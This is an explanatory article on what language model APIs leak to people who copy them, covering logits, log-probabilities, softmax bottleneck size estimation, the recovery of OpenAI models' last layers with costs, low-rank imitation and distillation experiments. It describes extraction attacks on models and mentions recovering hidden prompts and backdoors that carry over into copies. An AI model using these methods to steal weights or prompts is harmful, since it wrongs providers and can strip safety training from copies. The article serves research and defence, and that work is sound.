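# What Logits, Log-Probabilities and Text Outputs Reveal to Those Who Copy a Language Model

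## What can an API user see of a model, and what stays hidden?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep the networks on their own computers and sell access through an API, a programming interface that lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive an answer. The company that runs the model and sells access, called the provider, chooses whether each answer contains only text or also some of the numbers the model used to produce it.

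Providers disclose little else. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and cites competition and safety as reasons. But every answer depends on these hidden details, so answers contain some information about them. Researchers have spent about a decade measuring how much. Their results depend on what the answers include and on which hidden property someone is trying to recover.

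### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies are large. Qwen3-0.6B, the small open model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, used for most of their experiments, has 151,936 tokens. At each step the network processes the text so far and computes a logit, a raw score, for every one of them. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

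pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. The software either samples a token, which means drawing it at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 rounds. Each round produces a full set of logits, none of which are visible to a customer who gets only the text.

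Suppose the vocabulary had four tokens, and after "The weather today is" the model gave *sunny* a logit of 2, *cloudy* 1, *windy* 0 and *foggy* −1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Many systems let the user divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102, a flatter distribution in which the unlikely words turn up more often.

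### The levels of access

The table shows what different users would learn from this step at a temperature of 1. A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability.

| Access | What the user sees | What stays hidden at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 2, 1, 0, −1 | Nothing about the scores |
| All log-probabilities | −0.44, −1.44, −2.44, −3.44 | A constant that all four logits share |
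| Top-2 log-probabilities | *sunny* −0.44, *cloudy* −1.44 | How 0.119 divides between the other two words |
| Text only | *sunny* | All the probabilities |

Full logits and a complete list of log-probabilities give nearly the same information. If the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1, each log-probability is the logit minus 2.44, the logarithm of 11.475 (the sum of the logits' exponentials). Logits of 12, 11, 10 and 9 would produce the same list. Full-logit access is mostly theoretical. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that offered it, and they used it as a starting point for studying more restricted interfaces.

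Real interfaces that return scores have usually returned a top-k list, which gives values for only the k most likely tokens. OpenAI's since-archived developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) describes replies that give the log-probability of each token in the answer and of up to five of the most likely candidates at that position. In the four-word example with k = 2, the visible probabilities sum to 0.881, so the user can work out that the omitted tokens have a total probability of 0.119, called the hidden tail mass. The user can't tell how that mass is divided between *windy* and *foggy*.

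A top-2 list of raw logits would reveal less than that. The user would see the scores 2 and 1 but could not compute the sum in the softmax formula. They would know only that the other two logits are no higher than 1, so the tail mass could be anything from 0 to 0.35. Nie and colleagues therefore treat top-k raw logits and top-k log-probabilities as two different kinds of access, and the difference matters when reading results about "top-k logits". With true log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, the hidden tail mass of their Qwen model averaged 0.176. The toy figure of 0.119 is fairly close to this, although the real tail covers more than 150,000 tokens.

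Users can lose more information when they process the list. Many training pipelines rescale the visible probabilities to sum to 1, which turns 0.644 and 0.237 into 0.731 and 0.269. This preserves the ratio between the two, but any pair with the same ratio would give the same rescaled values, whether the missing mass were 0.119 or 0.5. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, proved more generally that a model trained only on rescaled lists gets no training signal about how much probability belongs in the tail.

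If the API returns only text, the user sees one word. Over many repeated requests, the model returns *sunny* about 64 times in 100 and *foggy* about 3 times, so the user can slowly estimate the probabilities, roughly, by counting. This works tolerably for four words, but a token with a probability of one in a million would take a million draws on average to appear once.

Scores can also carry information that the text leaves out. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three open models that handle both images and text, and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. A yes-or-no answer is a single bit. The logits for "Yes" and "No" revealed little more than things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Given more of the top logits, simple classifiers could also identify the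 sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't asked about, and to some degree the properties of other objects. The researchers had trained those classifiers on many labelled examples, so the information was present in the logits but not directly readable.

These levels are normally nested. A user who gets scores also gets the text, and a user with all the scores can make a top-k list from them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) described much the same levels for image classifiers, from the bare label through top-k scores to logits, and expected that more access would generally make copying more effective. Researchers often break the nesting in experiments to see what the logits contribute on their own. They may train one model on another's logits for a fixed set of prompts and withhold the answers that the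 other model would have written. If a model learns more from text than from logits in such an experiment, that doesn't mean a customer who receives both is worse off than one who receives only text.

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace is generated text like any other, sampled token by token from the same softmax. A provider can return the full trace, a summary of it or only the final answer. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show the full trace, as the newsletter Interconnects notes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Commercial providers have moved toward showing less. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, explains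 that a separate model writes the summary and that customers are billed for every token of the original trace.

### Distillation and model extraction

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Their insight was that a student can learn from the small probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. For example, a teacher might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities at a high temperature. The teacher made 67 errors.

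Hinton and colleagues owned both networks and wanted one that was cheaper to run. Much distillation is still done within one company or under a licence, but a distiller (anyone who trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs) may also have no permission.

Model extraction means recovering a model's weights, behaviour or other hidden properties by querying it. Distillation is one way of doing this. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that extraction was a practical problem for commercial services. They trained simple models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them so exactly that the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The copying relied on the precise confidence scores the services returned with each prediction. Without the scores, copying some types of model took up to 100 times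 as many queries, but it was still possible.

### A faithful copy and a capable one

Success in copying a model can mean two different things. Fidelity is how closely the student's output distribution matches the teacher's. Capability transfer is how much of the teacher's skill at a task the student gains.

A common measure of fidelity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ), where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. It is zero when the two are identical. Take a student that gives *sunny* 0.94 and each of the other words 0.02. It has the same favourite as the teacher, and a test that looked only at the likeliest word would find no difference between them, yet the divergence is about 0.49. For capability transfer, Nie and colleagues use the share of the teacher's advantage that the student picks up:

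(student's score − base model's score) / (teacher's score − base model's score)

The base model is the pretrained model that was trained further to produce the teacher. In the main experiment, the base model solved 4.0% of a set of school mathematics problems and the teacher solved 44.6%, so a student that solved 24.3% would have gained half the skill that the teacher gained from this training.

A student's closeness to the teacher's output distribution was a poor guide to how much of the teacher's mathematical skill it gained. One student learned from the teacher's full logits on Wikipedia text and closed 97% of the divergence that remained for a control student trained without a teacher, but it gained only 15% of the skill, compared with the control's 8%. Another student, which learned from top-k lists, gained 28% even though it ended up further from the teacher's distribution than the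 control. Nie and colleagues suggest that it had kept the teacher's most likely token at most positions while distorting the long tail, and the most likely token may be most of what a student needs to solve a mathematics problem. These results come from one small model whose students started from the teacher's own base model, so the exact percentages may not be typical.

The distinction between a faithful copy and an accurate one is older and better supported. Jagielski and colleagues observed that the two aims conflict whenever the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy must reproduce mistakes that an accurate one should avoid. They also found that fidelity is hard to reach by training. When they retrained a small classifier of clothing images with the same data and the same random choices as the original, the copies agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images. *Does Knowledge Distillation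 Really Work?* (2021) reported that image classifiers large enough to match their teachers perfectly often made very different predictions. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students agreed with their teachers and how well the students performed.

A provider that limits the scores it returns with an answer can make the output distribution much harder to reconstruct while doing little to stop a student model from learning the skill.

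### What there is to recover

The properties that a provider might want to keep to itself include:

- the model's size and weights, from the width of its layers to the learned numbers themselves
- its output distribution, meaning the probabilities it would give every token after any prompt
- its skills, such as writing and debugging code
- its reasoning, as set down in full traces
- its traits and backdoors, a trait being a general disposition such as a bias and a backdoor a behaviour that only a particular trigger in the prompt sets off
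- hidden prompts, the instructions that a provider or app developer places ahead of the user's text, and the training data, parts of which models memorise

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers much of this topic under the headings functionality, training data and prompts.

A competitor mostly wants the model's skills, and wants its reasoning as a means to them. Training a strong model from scratch is expensive, so a student model that can do the same work is a success even if it words its answers differently or avoids some of the teacher's errors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses rival laboratories of copying from Claude. It describes them as collecting either good answers to train on directly or large numbers of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial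 and error. Neither use requires the teacher's exact probabilities. Knowing the size of a rival's model might help a competitor estimate the rival's costs, but it would not improve the student's skills.

An attacker has more use for fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues use the term reconnaissance for the motive of building a copy to study freely before attacking the original. An input that fools the copy is more likely to fool the original if the two make the same mistakes, so the attacker wants the copy to keep errors that a competitor would prefer to remove. Tramèr and colleagues had in mind spam and fraud filters, as well as the private records used to train some models. With a language model, an attacker may want only the hidden prompt and the memorised data. A backdoor is also useful to anyone who knows its trigger. A competitor would prefer a copy without the backdoor, but a student model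 may pick up unwanted traits along with the skills.

Some people fit both descriptions. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the AI developers' industry body Frontier Model Forum, is mainly concerned with malicious actors who want the same capabilities as a competitor, such as coding and scientific reasoning, and who would be content for the copy to lose the teacher's safety training.

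## What do full logits reveal about a model's size and weights?

Full logits reveal a model's width and most of the information in its last layer of weights. Both results follow from how a language model computes its logits.

By the time the network reaches its last layer, it has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer is a matrix, W, with one row of d learned weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies a token's row by the hidden vector, entry by entry, and the sum of the products is the token's logit. For the whole vocabulary at once, this is

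z = W h

The number d is the model's hidden size, or width, and it is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of open models, has hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The largest version computes 32,000 logits from 8,192 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

### Why the logits give away the width

Take a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two. The table shows the logits after three different prompts.

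| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sunny* | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| *cloudy* | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| *windy* | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *foggy* | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −5 |
| *rainy* | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The logits after prompt C are three times those after prompt A, minus those after prompt B. For *foggy*, 3 × (−1) − 2 = −5, and the same calculation works in every row. A similar relation holds for any three prompts because this model's hidden vectors have only two entries, and among any three lists of two numbers, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. In mathematical terms, any three of the logit vectors are linearly dependent, so every logit vector this model can produce lies on one plane in five-dimensional space.

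A real model's logit vectors likewise lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary. Someone who sees only the logits, and not W or the hidden vectors, can still count how many of the logit vectors are linearly independent. This count stops at d, just as it stops at two in the example.

Rounding makes the count slightly inexact, because a vector that should be an exact weighted sum of others comes out a little off. Researchers therefore compute singular values, which measure how far a collection of vectors spreads in each independent direction, and look for the point where they drop to nearly zero. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose hidden sizes they knew. Five estimates were within one of the true size. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768 but was estimated at 757 because it uses only 757 of its dimensions.

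Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. For each prompt, they differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all tokens, about 4.44 for prompt A and 7.07 for prompt B. Because this constant shifts every token's score equally, it adds at most one dimension. In the five-token example, log-probabilities would fill at most three dimensions instead of two. Some models also add a fixed bias to each token's logit, which can add another dimension. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) gives the limit with both additions as d + 2. An observer can remove the shared constant by subtracting each list's average from its entries.

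Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this restriction the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). They worried that it could limit the quality of models, because natural language might need more independent directions than the last layer allows. But it may not need that many. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that next-token frequencies in a sample of natural text fitted well into 2,560 dimensions, the hidden size of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, although a larger sample might need more. Essentially all current language models still have the bottleneck.

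### The last layer of OpenAI's models

Users could once rebuild the full logits from APIs that returned only restricted scores. Carlini and colleagues used this in 2024 to test the argument on five commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five size estimates were exactly right.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
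| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, and then deleted the data. For the other models, they estimated the price but did not extract the weights. The often-quoted $2,000 for GPT-3.5 is one of these estimates, and it applies to the cheaper of the two versions. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to prevent this kind of extraction or make it more expensive.

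They recovered the last layer "up to symmetries". The five-token example shows what this means. Suppose an outsider sees the logits after prompts A and B and uses those two columns of numbers in place of W. The hidden vectors would then have to be (1, 0) for prompt A, (0, 1) for B and (3, −1) for C. This matrix would produce exactly the same logits as W, but it would describe the hidden vectors in different coordinates.

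In general, the recovered matrix is W multiplied by an unknown d × d matrix G. The original model's hidden vectors are h, the copy's would be G⁻¹h, and the two changes cancel:

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h

For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, W has about 410 million entries and G has about 17 million, or 4% as many. After Carlini and colleagues accounted for G, their recovered weights for ada and babbage had a typical error of less than 0.001. They also proved that nobody could recover W exactly from the outputs of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In principle, an attacker could narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which would leave about half as many unknown numbers, but Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to do this.

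They recovered none of the other layers. The last layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is 0.4%. The remaining layers turn a prompt into a hidden vector, so someone who has only the last layer can't answer a new prompt. They can only work backwards from the full probabilities for a prompt, if they already have them, to its hidden vector, up to the same kind of unknown matrix. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this to recover hidden prompts.

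Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. Their work matters mainly because it showed for the first time that outsiders could obtain some exact weights from a model in commercial use.

### Estimating size and identifying models

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for less than $1,000, and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the model's hidden size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two, and that about 500 faulty outputs had inflated the count. OpenAI has not confirmed this guess.

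They then estimated the size of the whole model. Most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo might use about that many for each token. This inference is much weaker than the linear algebra, because some models contain many specialised parts and use only a few at a time. Such a model could have far more parameters in total with the same hidden size.

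Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the information. Two models with the same hidden size still have different matrices, so their logits lie in different d-dimensional spaces, and the space acts as a signature. When they took an output from one saved training stage of the small open model Pythia-70m, it fitted the space of that stage and not those of the stages just before and after. They didn't need to know the prompt. A customer could use such a test to learn whether a provider had quietly changed its model:

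- If the logits for a prompt change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.
- If the space changes too, the provider has changed the last layer, as it would by retraining the whole model.

The test could also catch a company that sold access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence, though the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these uses outweighed the harm to providers.

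In nearly all current models, logits also lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, which is a tighter constraint than the flat space. These models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on the surface of a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches the sphere into the ellipse. Carlini and colleagues described this constraint in 2024, along with a way to recover it from a model's outputs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipse to the outputs of a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden size of 64. The fit gave close estimates of how the last layer stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere, which the flat space alone does not reveal.

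The method is very slow for larger models. The time to fit the ellipse grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so going from 64 to 4,096 would multiply the time by about 69 billion. Finlayson and colleagues consider this infeasible for production models, and they propose using the difficulty to verify where outputs came from. A provider could share the ellipse with a trusted auditor, who could then check that a set of log-probabilities came from the provider's model, while outsiders would find such a set very hard to fake.

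### Recovering weights deeper in the network

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover weights from the layers before the last one, because those layers are not linear. Several papers from 2026 show how to recover such weights, but from isolated parts of a transformer and with a kind of access that no language model API provides.

Most of this work concerns attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different positions in the text. A model runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies what an outsider can learn about attention weights from outputs alone, in a setting it describes as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) proved that an outsider can recover all the heads of a layer,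 apart from differences that don't affect the output, with 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, where H is the number of heads and d is the width. With 8 heads and a width of 256, this is about 2.1 million queries. Their proof assumes that the outsider can input any list of real numbers and get back an exact answer.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, dropped the assumption that the model's answers are exact. They recovered a complete block (the unit that a transformer repeats many times), including its attention heads and the feed-forward network that follows them. The largest block had about 1 million parameters, and recovering it took less than one query for every two parameters. On new inputs, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%, even when the original ran in a coarse 16-bit number format.

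This goes well beyond recovering one linear layer, but it assumes that the outsider knows the block's architecture, chooses its input vectors freely and sees its output vector directly. Users of a real API can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the outputs they see have passed through dozens of blocks and the last layer. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues published a method for recovering several layers at once, which has so far worked on small synthetic models. According to Zheng and colleagues, it also needs the final internal vector at every position in the text, with far more digits than models normally compute.

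### Copying the outputs without the weights

A distiller doesn't need the original weights if another program produces the same outputs. Full logits might make it possible in principle to build such a program, because they have a simple structure across many contexts as well as at a single step.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges logits in a very large table. Each row is a history, such as "The weather today is". Each column is a possible continuation, such as "sunny and", paired with a candidate for the next token, such as "warm". The entry for this example is the logit the model gives "warm" after "The weather today is sunny and", minus the average logit over all tokens. A complete row would contain everything needed to predict how the model would continue from that history.

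The rank of a table is the number of independent rows it contains. With one continuation, the last layer limits the rank to d. With two, the limit is 2d, because the model computes a new hidden vector after each continuation. With thousands, the last layer hardly limits the rank. Yet tables with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations were close to tables of much lower rank, both for four transformers with 1 to 7 billion parameters and for Mamba, which has a different design.

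The researchers again used singular values to measure this. The i-th value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α. If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the table, but if α is below 0.5, the rank has to grow with the table. The open model OLMo-7b had an α of 0.536, just above the threshold. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an α of 0.374, so the structure comes from training, not the architecture. The relationships between histories also largely survived when the researchers replaced the continuations with scrambled text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) has since used a similar low-rank structure to explain how a student model picks up hidden traits.

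If the rank is low, every row is a weighted sum of the rows for a small set of histories, so those histories can stand in for all the others. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) uses this to prove that a learner who can submit any text and see the log-probability of every possible next token can build a close imitation of the model in polynomial time. This means the work grows as a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. The imitation is a program that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the model, but it doesn't contain the model's weights.

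The scores are essential to this result. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve from random samples of text. Samples also give almost no information about very unlikely continuations, and small differences there can become large when the learner combines rows. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) had proved a similar theorem for models whose probabilities, rather than logits, have low rank. Real language models do not fit that description. Two different histories usually lead to continuations that barely overlap, so the rows of a probability table have almost nothing in common.

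The newer theorem is closer to real models but still assumes a much better low-rank fit than anyone has measured. It requires the error of the best rank-r approximation to shrink like 1/r^C, where C is a large constant. In the OLMo2-1b model, the error shrank like 1/r^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024.

Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. With a rank of 4,000, the imitation produced mostly readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". Production models are thousands of times larger, and their providers don't offer the full log-probabilities that the algorithm needs.

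## How much of a model's output distribution and skill does each level of access pass on?

Nie and colleagues calculated how much of a model's output distribution a top-k list leaves undetermined. They then measured how much skill students gained from short lists, full logits and the teacher's text, and found that the students trained on text gained the most.

### Which distributions fit a top-k list

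When an API returns only the k highest logits at one step, the user knows that each hidden logit is no higher than the lowest visible one, so many output distributions remain possible. To measure how far apart two of them can be, Nie and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when no token has a nonzero probability in both. At a distance of 0.3, the probability of any token or group of tokens differs by at most 0.3 between the two distributions.

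They proved that the greatest distance between two distributions that fit the list is

U = (V − k)·exp(τ) / [Z + (V − k)·exp(τ)]

Here V is the vocabulary size, k is the number of visible tokens, τ is the lowest visible logit and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits. If every hidden token tied with the lowest visible token, the hidden tokens would add (V − k)·exp(τ) to the softmax sum. U is therefore also the largest hidden tail mass consistent with the list.

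If a vocabulary has ten tokens and the two visible logits are 3 and 1, their exponentials are 20.09 and 2.72, which sum to Z = 22.80. Eight hidden tokens, each with a logit of 1, would add 21.75 to that sum, so U is 21.75 / 44.55, or about 0.49. The table shows the two extremes.

| | Lightest possible tail | Heaviest possible tail |
|---|---|---|
| Token with logit 3 | 0.881 | 0.451 |
| Token with logit 1 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
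| Each of the eight hidden tokens | 0 | 0.061 |
| Hidden tail mass | 0 | 0.488 |

These two distributions are as far apart as any two that fit the list can be. Every distribution that fits the list has the same ratios between the visible tokens' probabilities, so they can differ only in how much probability the tail holds and how that probability is divided among the tail tokens.

True log-probabilities remove most of this freedom. If the visible probabilities add up to 0.9, the hidden tail mass is exactly 0.1, and every distribution that fits gives the visible tokens the same probabilities. Two such distributions can still be 0.1 apart if they place the whole tail on different hidden tokens. The ambiguity therefore falls from 0.49 to the hidden tail mass, 0.1.

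### How large the ambiguity is for real models

Nie and colleagues computed U at 3,200 positions for their mathematics teacher, a version of Qwen3-0.6B. U averaged 0.908 with 20 visible logits and was still 0.809 with 100. For a second open model, Llama-3.2-1B, U was 0.942 with 20.

The values are so high because the vocabulary is large. With 20 of 151,936 tokens visible, the formula multiplies exp(τ) by 151,916. For U to fall even to 0.5, the exponentials of the visible logits would have to add up to 151,916 times the smallest of them. That can happen where the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and U varied a good deal between positions, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

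But U is a worst case that assumes all 151,916 hidden tokens tie with the twentieth, which is unrealistic. The actual hidden tail mass at k = 20 averaged 0.176. A user with true log-probabilities would know the tail mass at each position, so their average ambiguity would be the same 0.176, about a fifth of the ambiguity with raw logits.

A distiller who has only raw logits must choose a compromise between light and heavy tails. In the ten-token example, the best compromise gives the hidden tokens 19% of the probability, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.22 whichever extreme is true. For the Qwen teacher at k = 20, the same calculation gives 0.54 per token, and no method can guarantee a smaller error from one such list. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, a distiller would need U to be about 0.25.

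Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Many teachers are fine-tuned versions of open models, so a distiller may have the base model's logits for the hidden tokens. If fine-tuning raised none of those logits by more than 1, the average U at k = 20 falls from 0.908 to 0.492. With a limit of 2 it falls to 0.573, and with a limit of 5, to 0.752. A distiller can't check this assumption, because the teacher's logits for those tokens are hidden. Nie and colleagues checked it for their teacher, and it held poorly. The largest rise at a position had a median of 4.25 and exceeded 5 at 21% of positions.

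Someone who already had the teacher's last layer of weights could even recover the full distribution from a long enough list of log-probabilities, because the list determines the hidden vector. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed on seven open models that the list needs one more entry than the model's hidden size, or 4,097 entries for a hidden size of 4,096. The lists in the distillation studies they surveyed were between 14 and about 500 times too short.

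All these limits apply to one position at a time. A student trains on many positions, and regularities across them, such as the low logit rank that Golowich and colleagues found, might narrow the range further. When Nie and colleagues trained students on Wikipedia text with rescaled top-k lists, the divergence from the teacher fell from 3.15 with one visible token to 0.69 with 100. At k = 20 it was 1.18, worse than the 1.04 of a control student that had no teacher. How much of the distribution a student recovers also depends on the training method. With the same 20 tokens, a method that also used the ranking of the visible tokens and the ceiling on the hidden ones reduced the divergence to 0.41.

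### Scores on questions and worked solutions

Nie and colleagues measured skill with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written-out solutions. The teacher had gained its skill from fine-tuning on the 7,473 training problems, and they tried to pass this gain on to fresh copies of the base model. They also fine-tuned a teacher on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, which raised its score from 2.0% to 29.0%, and tried to pass on that gain in the same way. The table gives the share of the teacher's gain that students acquired, averaged over three runs.

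| What the student learned from | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k scores on prompts | 11.8% | 46.3% |
| Full logits on prompts | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| Solutions the teacher wrote | 96.1% | 100% |

In mathematics, the gaps between access levels are far larger than the differences between runs. The three top-k students gained 8% to 14% of the skill, and the three full-logit students gained 54% to 58%. About 2,000 written solutions were enough for the students in the last row to reach the result shown there. When Nie and colleagues added logit training to those solutions, the students reached 102.6%, which matches the teacher to within the spread between runs.

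The student mentioned earlier, which closed 97% of the divergence but gained only 15% of the mathematical skill, was trained on full logits for Wikipedia text. The same training method on mathematics questions raised the skill gained to 56.5%, so changing the prompts alone added 41 points. The 97% was also measured on Wikipedia text, which partly explains the gap between closeness and skill, since a student can match its teacher's predictions about encyclopedia articles without learning to do arithmetic.

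The last row of the table doesn't show that text carries more information than logits, because the logit students never trained on the teacher's solutions. Consider the problem "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. How many are left?" At each word of the question, the teacher's logits give its predictions for the next word of the question. After the last word, they show how a solution might begin. They don't cover the step from 12 × 8 to 96 or from 96 − 70 to 26, because those steps come later in the text. The other students trained on written solutions that included every step, so the two groups differed in both the kind of signal they received and the part of the text it covered.

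Nie and colleagues say their logit results apply only to prompts. They treat scores collected along a generated answer, which is how customers normally receive them, as equivalent to having the answer.

The gap between top-k scores and full logits is cleaner evidence, because both groups of students trained on the same questions. Full logits raised the mathematics result by 45 points, but the two code results differed by less than the spread between runs. Nie and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends more on seeing a chain of steps, but they tested only one set of problems in each field, and the code set had only 200 problems.

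The teachers and students were also unusually well matched, because they were all copies of one small model. When Nie and colleagues used a Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion, the top-k students ended up no closer to the teacher than the control did. Full logits still helped slightly, reducing the divergence from 0.559 to 0.512. Nie and colleagues didn't measure skill in that test or in their tests with Llama models. The percentages in the table may therefore be higher than a distiller with a different base model would get.

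### The same text with more or fewer scores

A fairer comparison gives every student the same text and varies only the scores. In theory, text sampled from a teacher gives the same training signal as the teacher's full logits, but with more noise. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes training on such text as a Monte Carlo approximation, which estimates an average from random draws.

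In the four-word weather example, the teacher gives *sunny*, *cloudy*, *windy* and *foggy* probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. Suppose an untrained student gives each word 0.25. With full logits, the training signal for each logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's: +0.394, −0.013, −0.163 and −0.218. With text alone, the student gets one sampled word. If the word is *sunny*, the signal is +0.75 for *sunny* and −0.25 for each of the others. If it is *foggy*, the +0.75 goes to *foggy*. A single draw can mislead, but the average signal over many draws approaches the one that full logits give.

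A rescaled top-2 list gives the targets 0.731, 0.269, 0 and 0 every time, so there is no noise, but the average is wrong and more data won't correct it.

In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters when a model learns from scratch. They trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text and varied only the information the students received from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Lower loss means that a student predicts the text better.

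| Training signal at each position | Loss |
|---|---|
| The actual next token, no teacher | 2.81 |
| The teacher's top 12 probabilities | 2.87 |
| The teacher's top 50 | 2.80 |
| The teacher's top 300 | 2.76 |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution | 2.75 |
| The teacher's full distribution | 2.75 |

Students trained on the teacher's 12 most likely tokens did worse than students with no teacher, while 12 randomly drawn tokens worked as well as the full distribution. The top-12 lists made students overconfident about common words and taught them nothing about rare ones. When Anshumann and colleagues added a category for the total probability of all other tokens to a 50-token list, the share of the full distribution's benefit that students gained rose from 5% to 59%. That total can be calculated from a list of true log-probabilities, but not from a list of raw logits.

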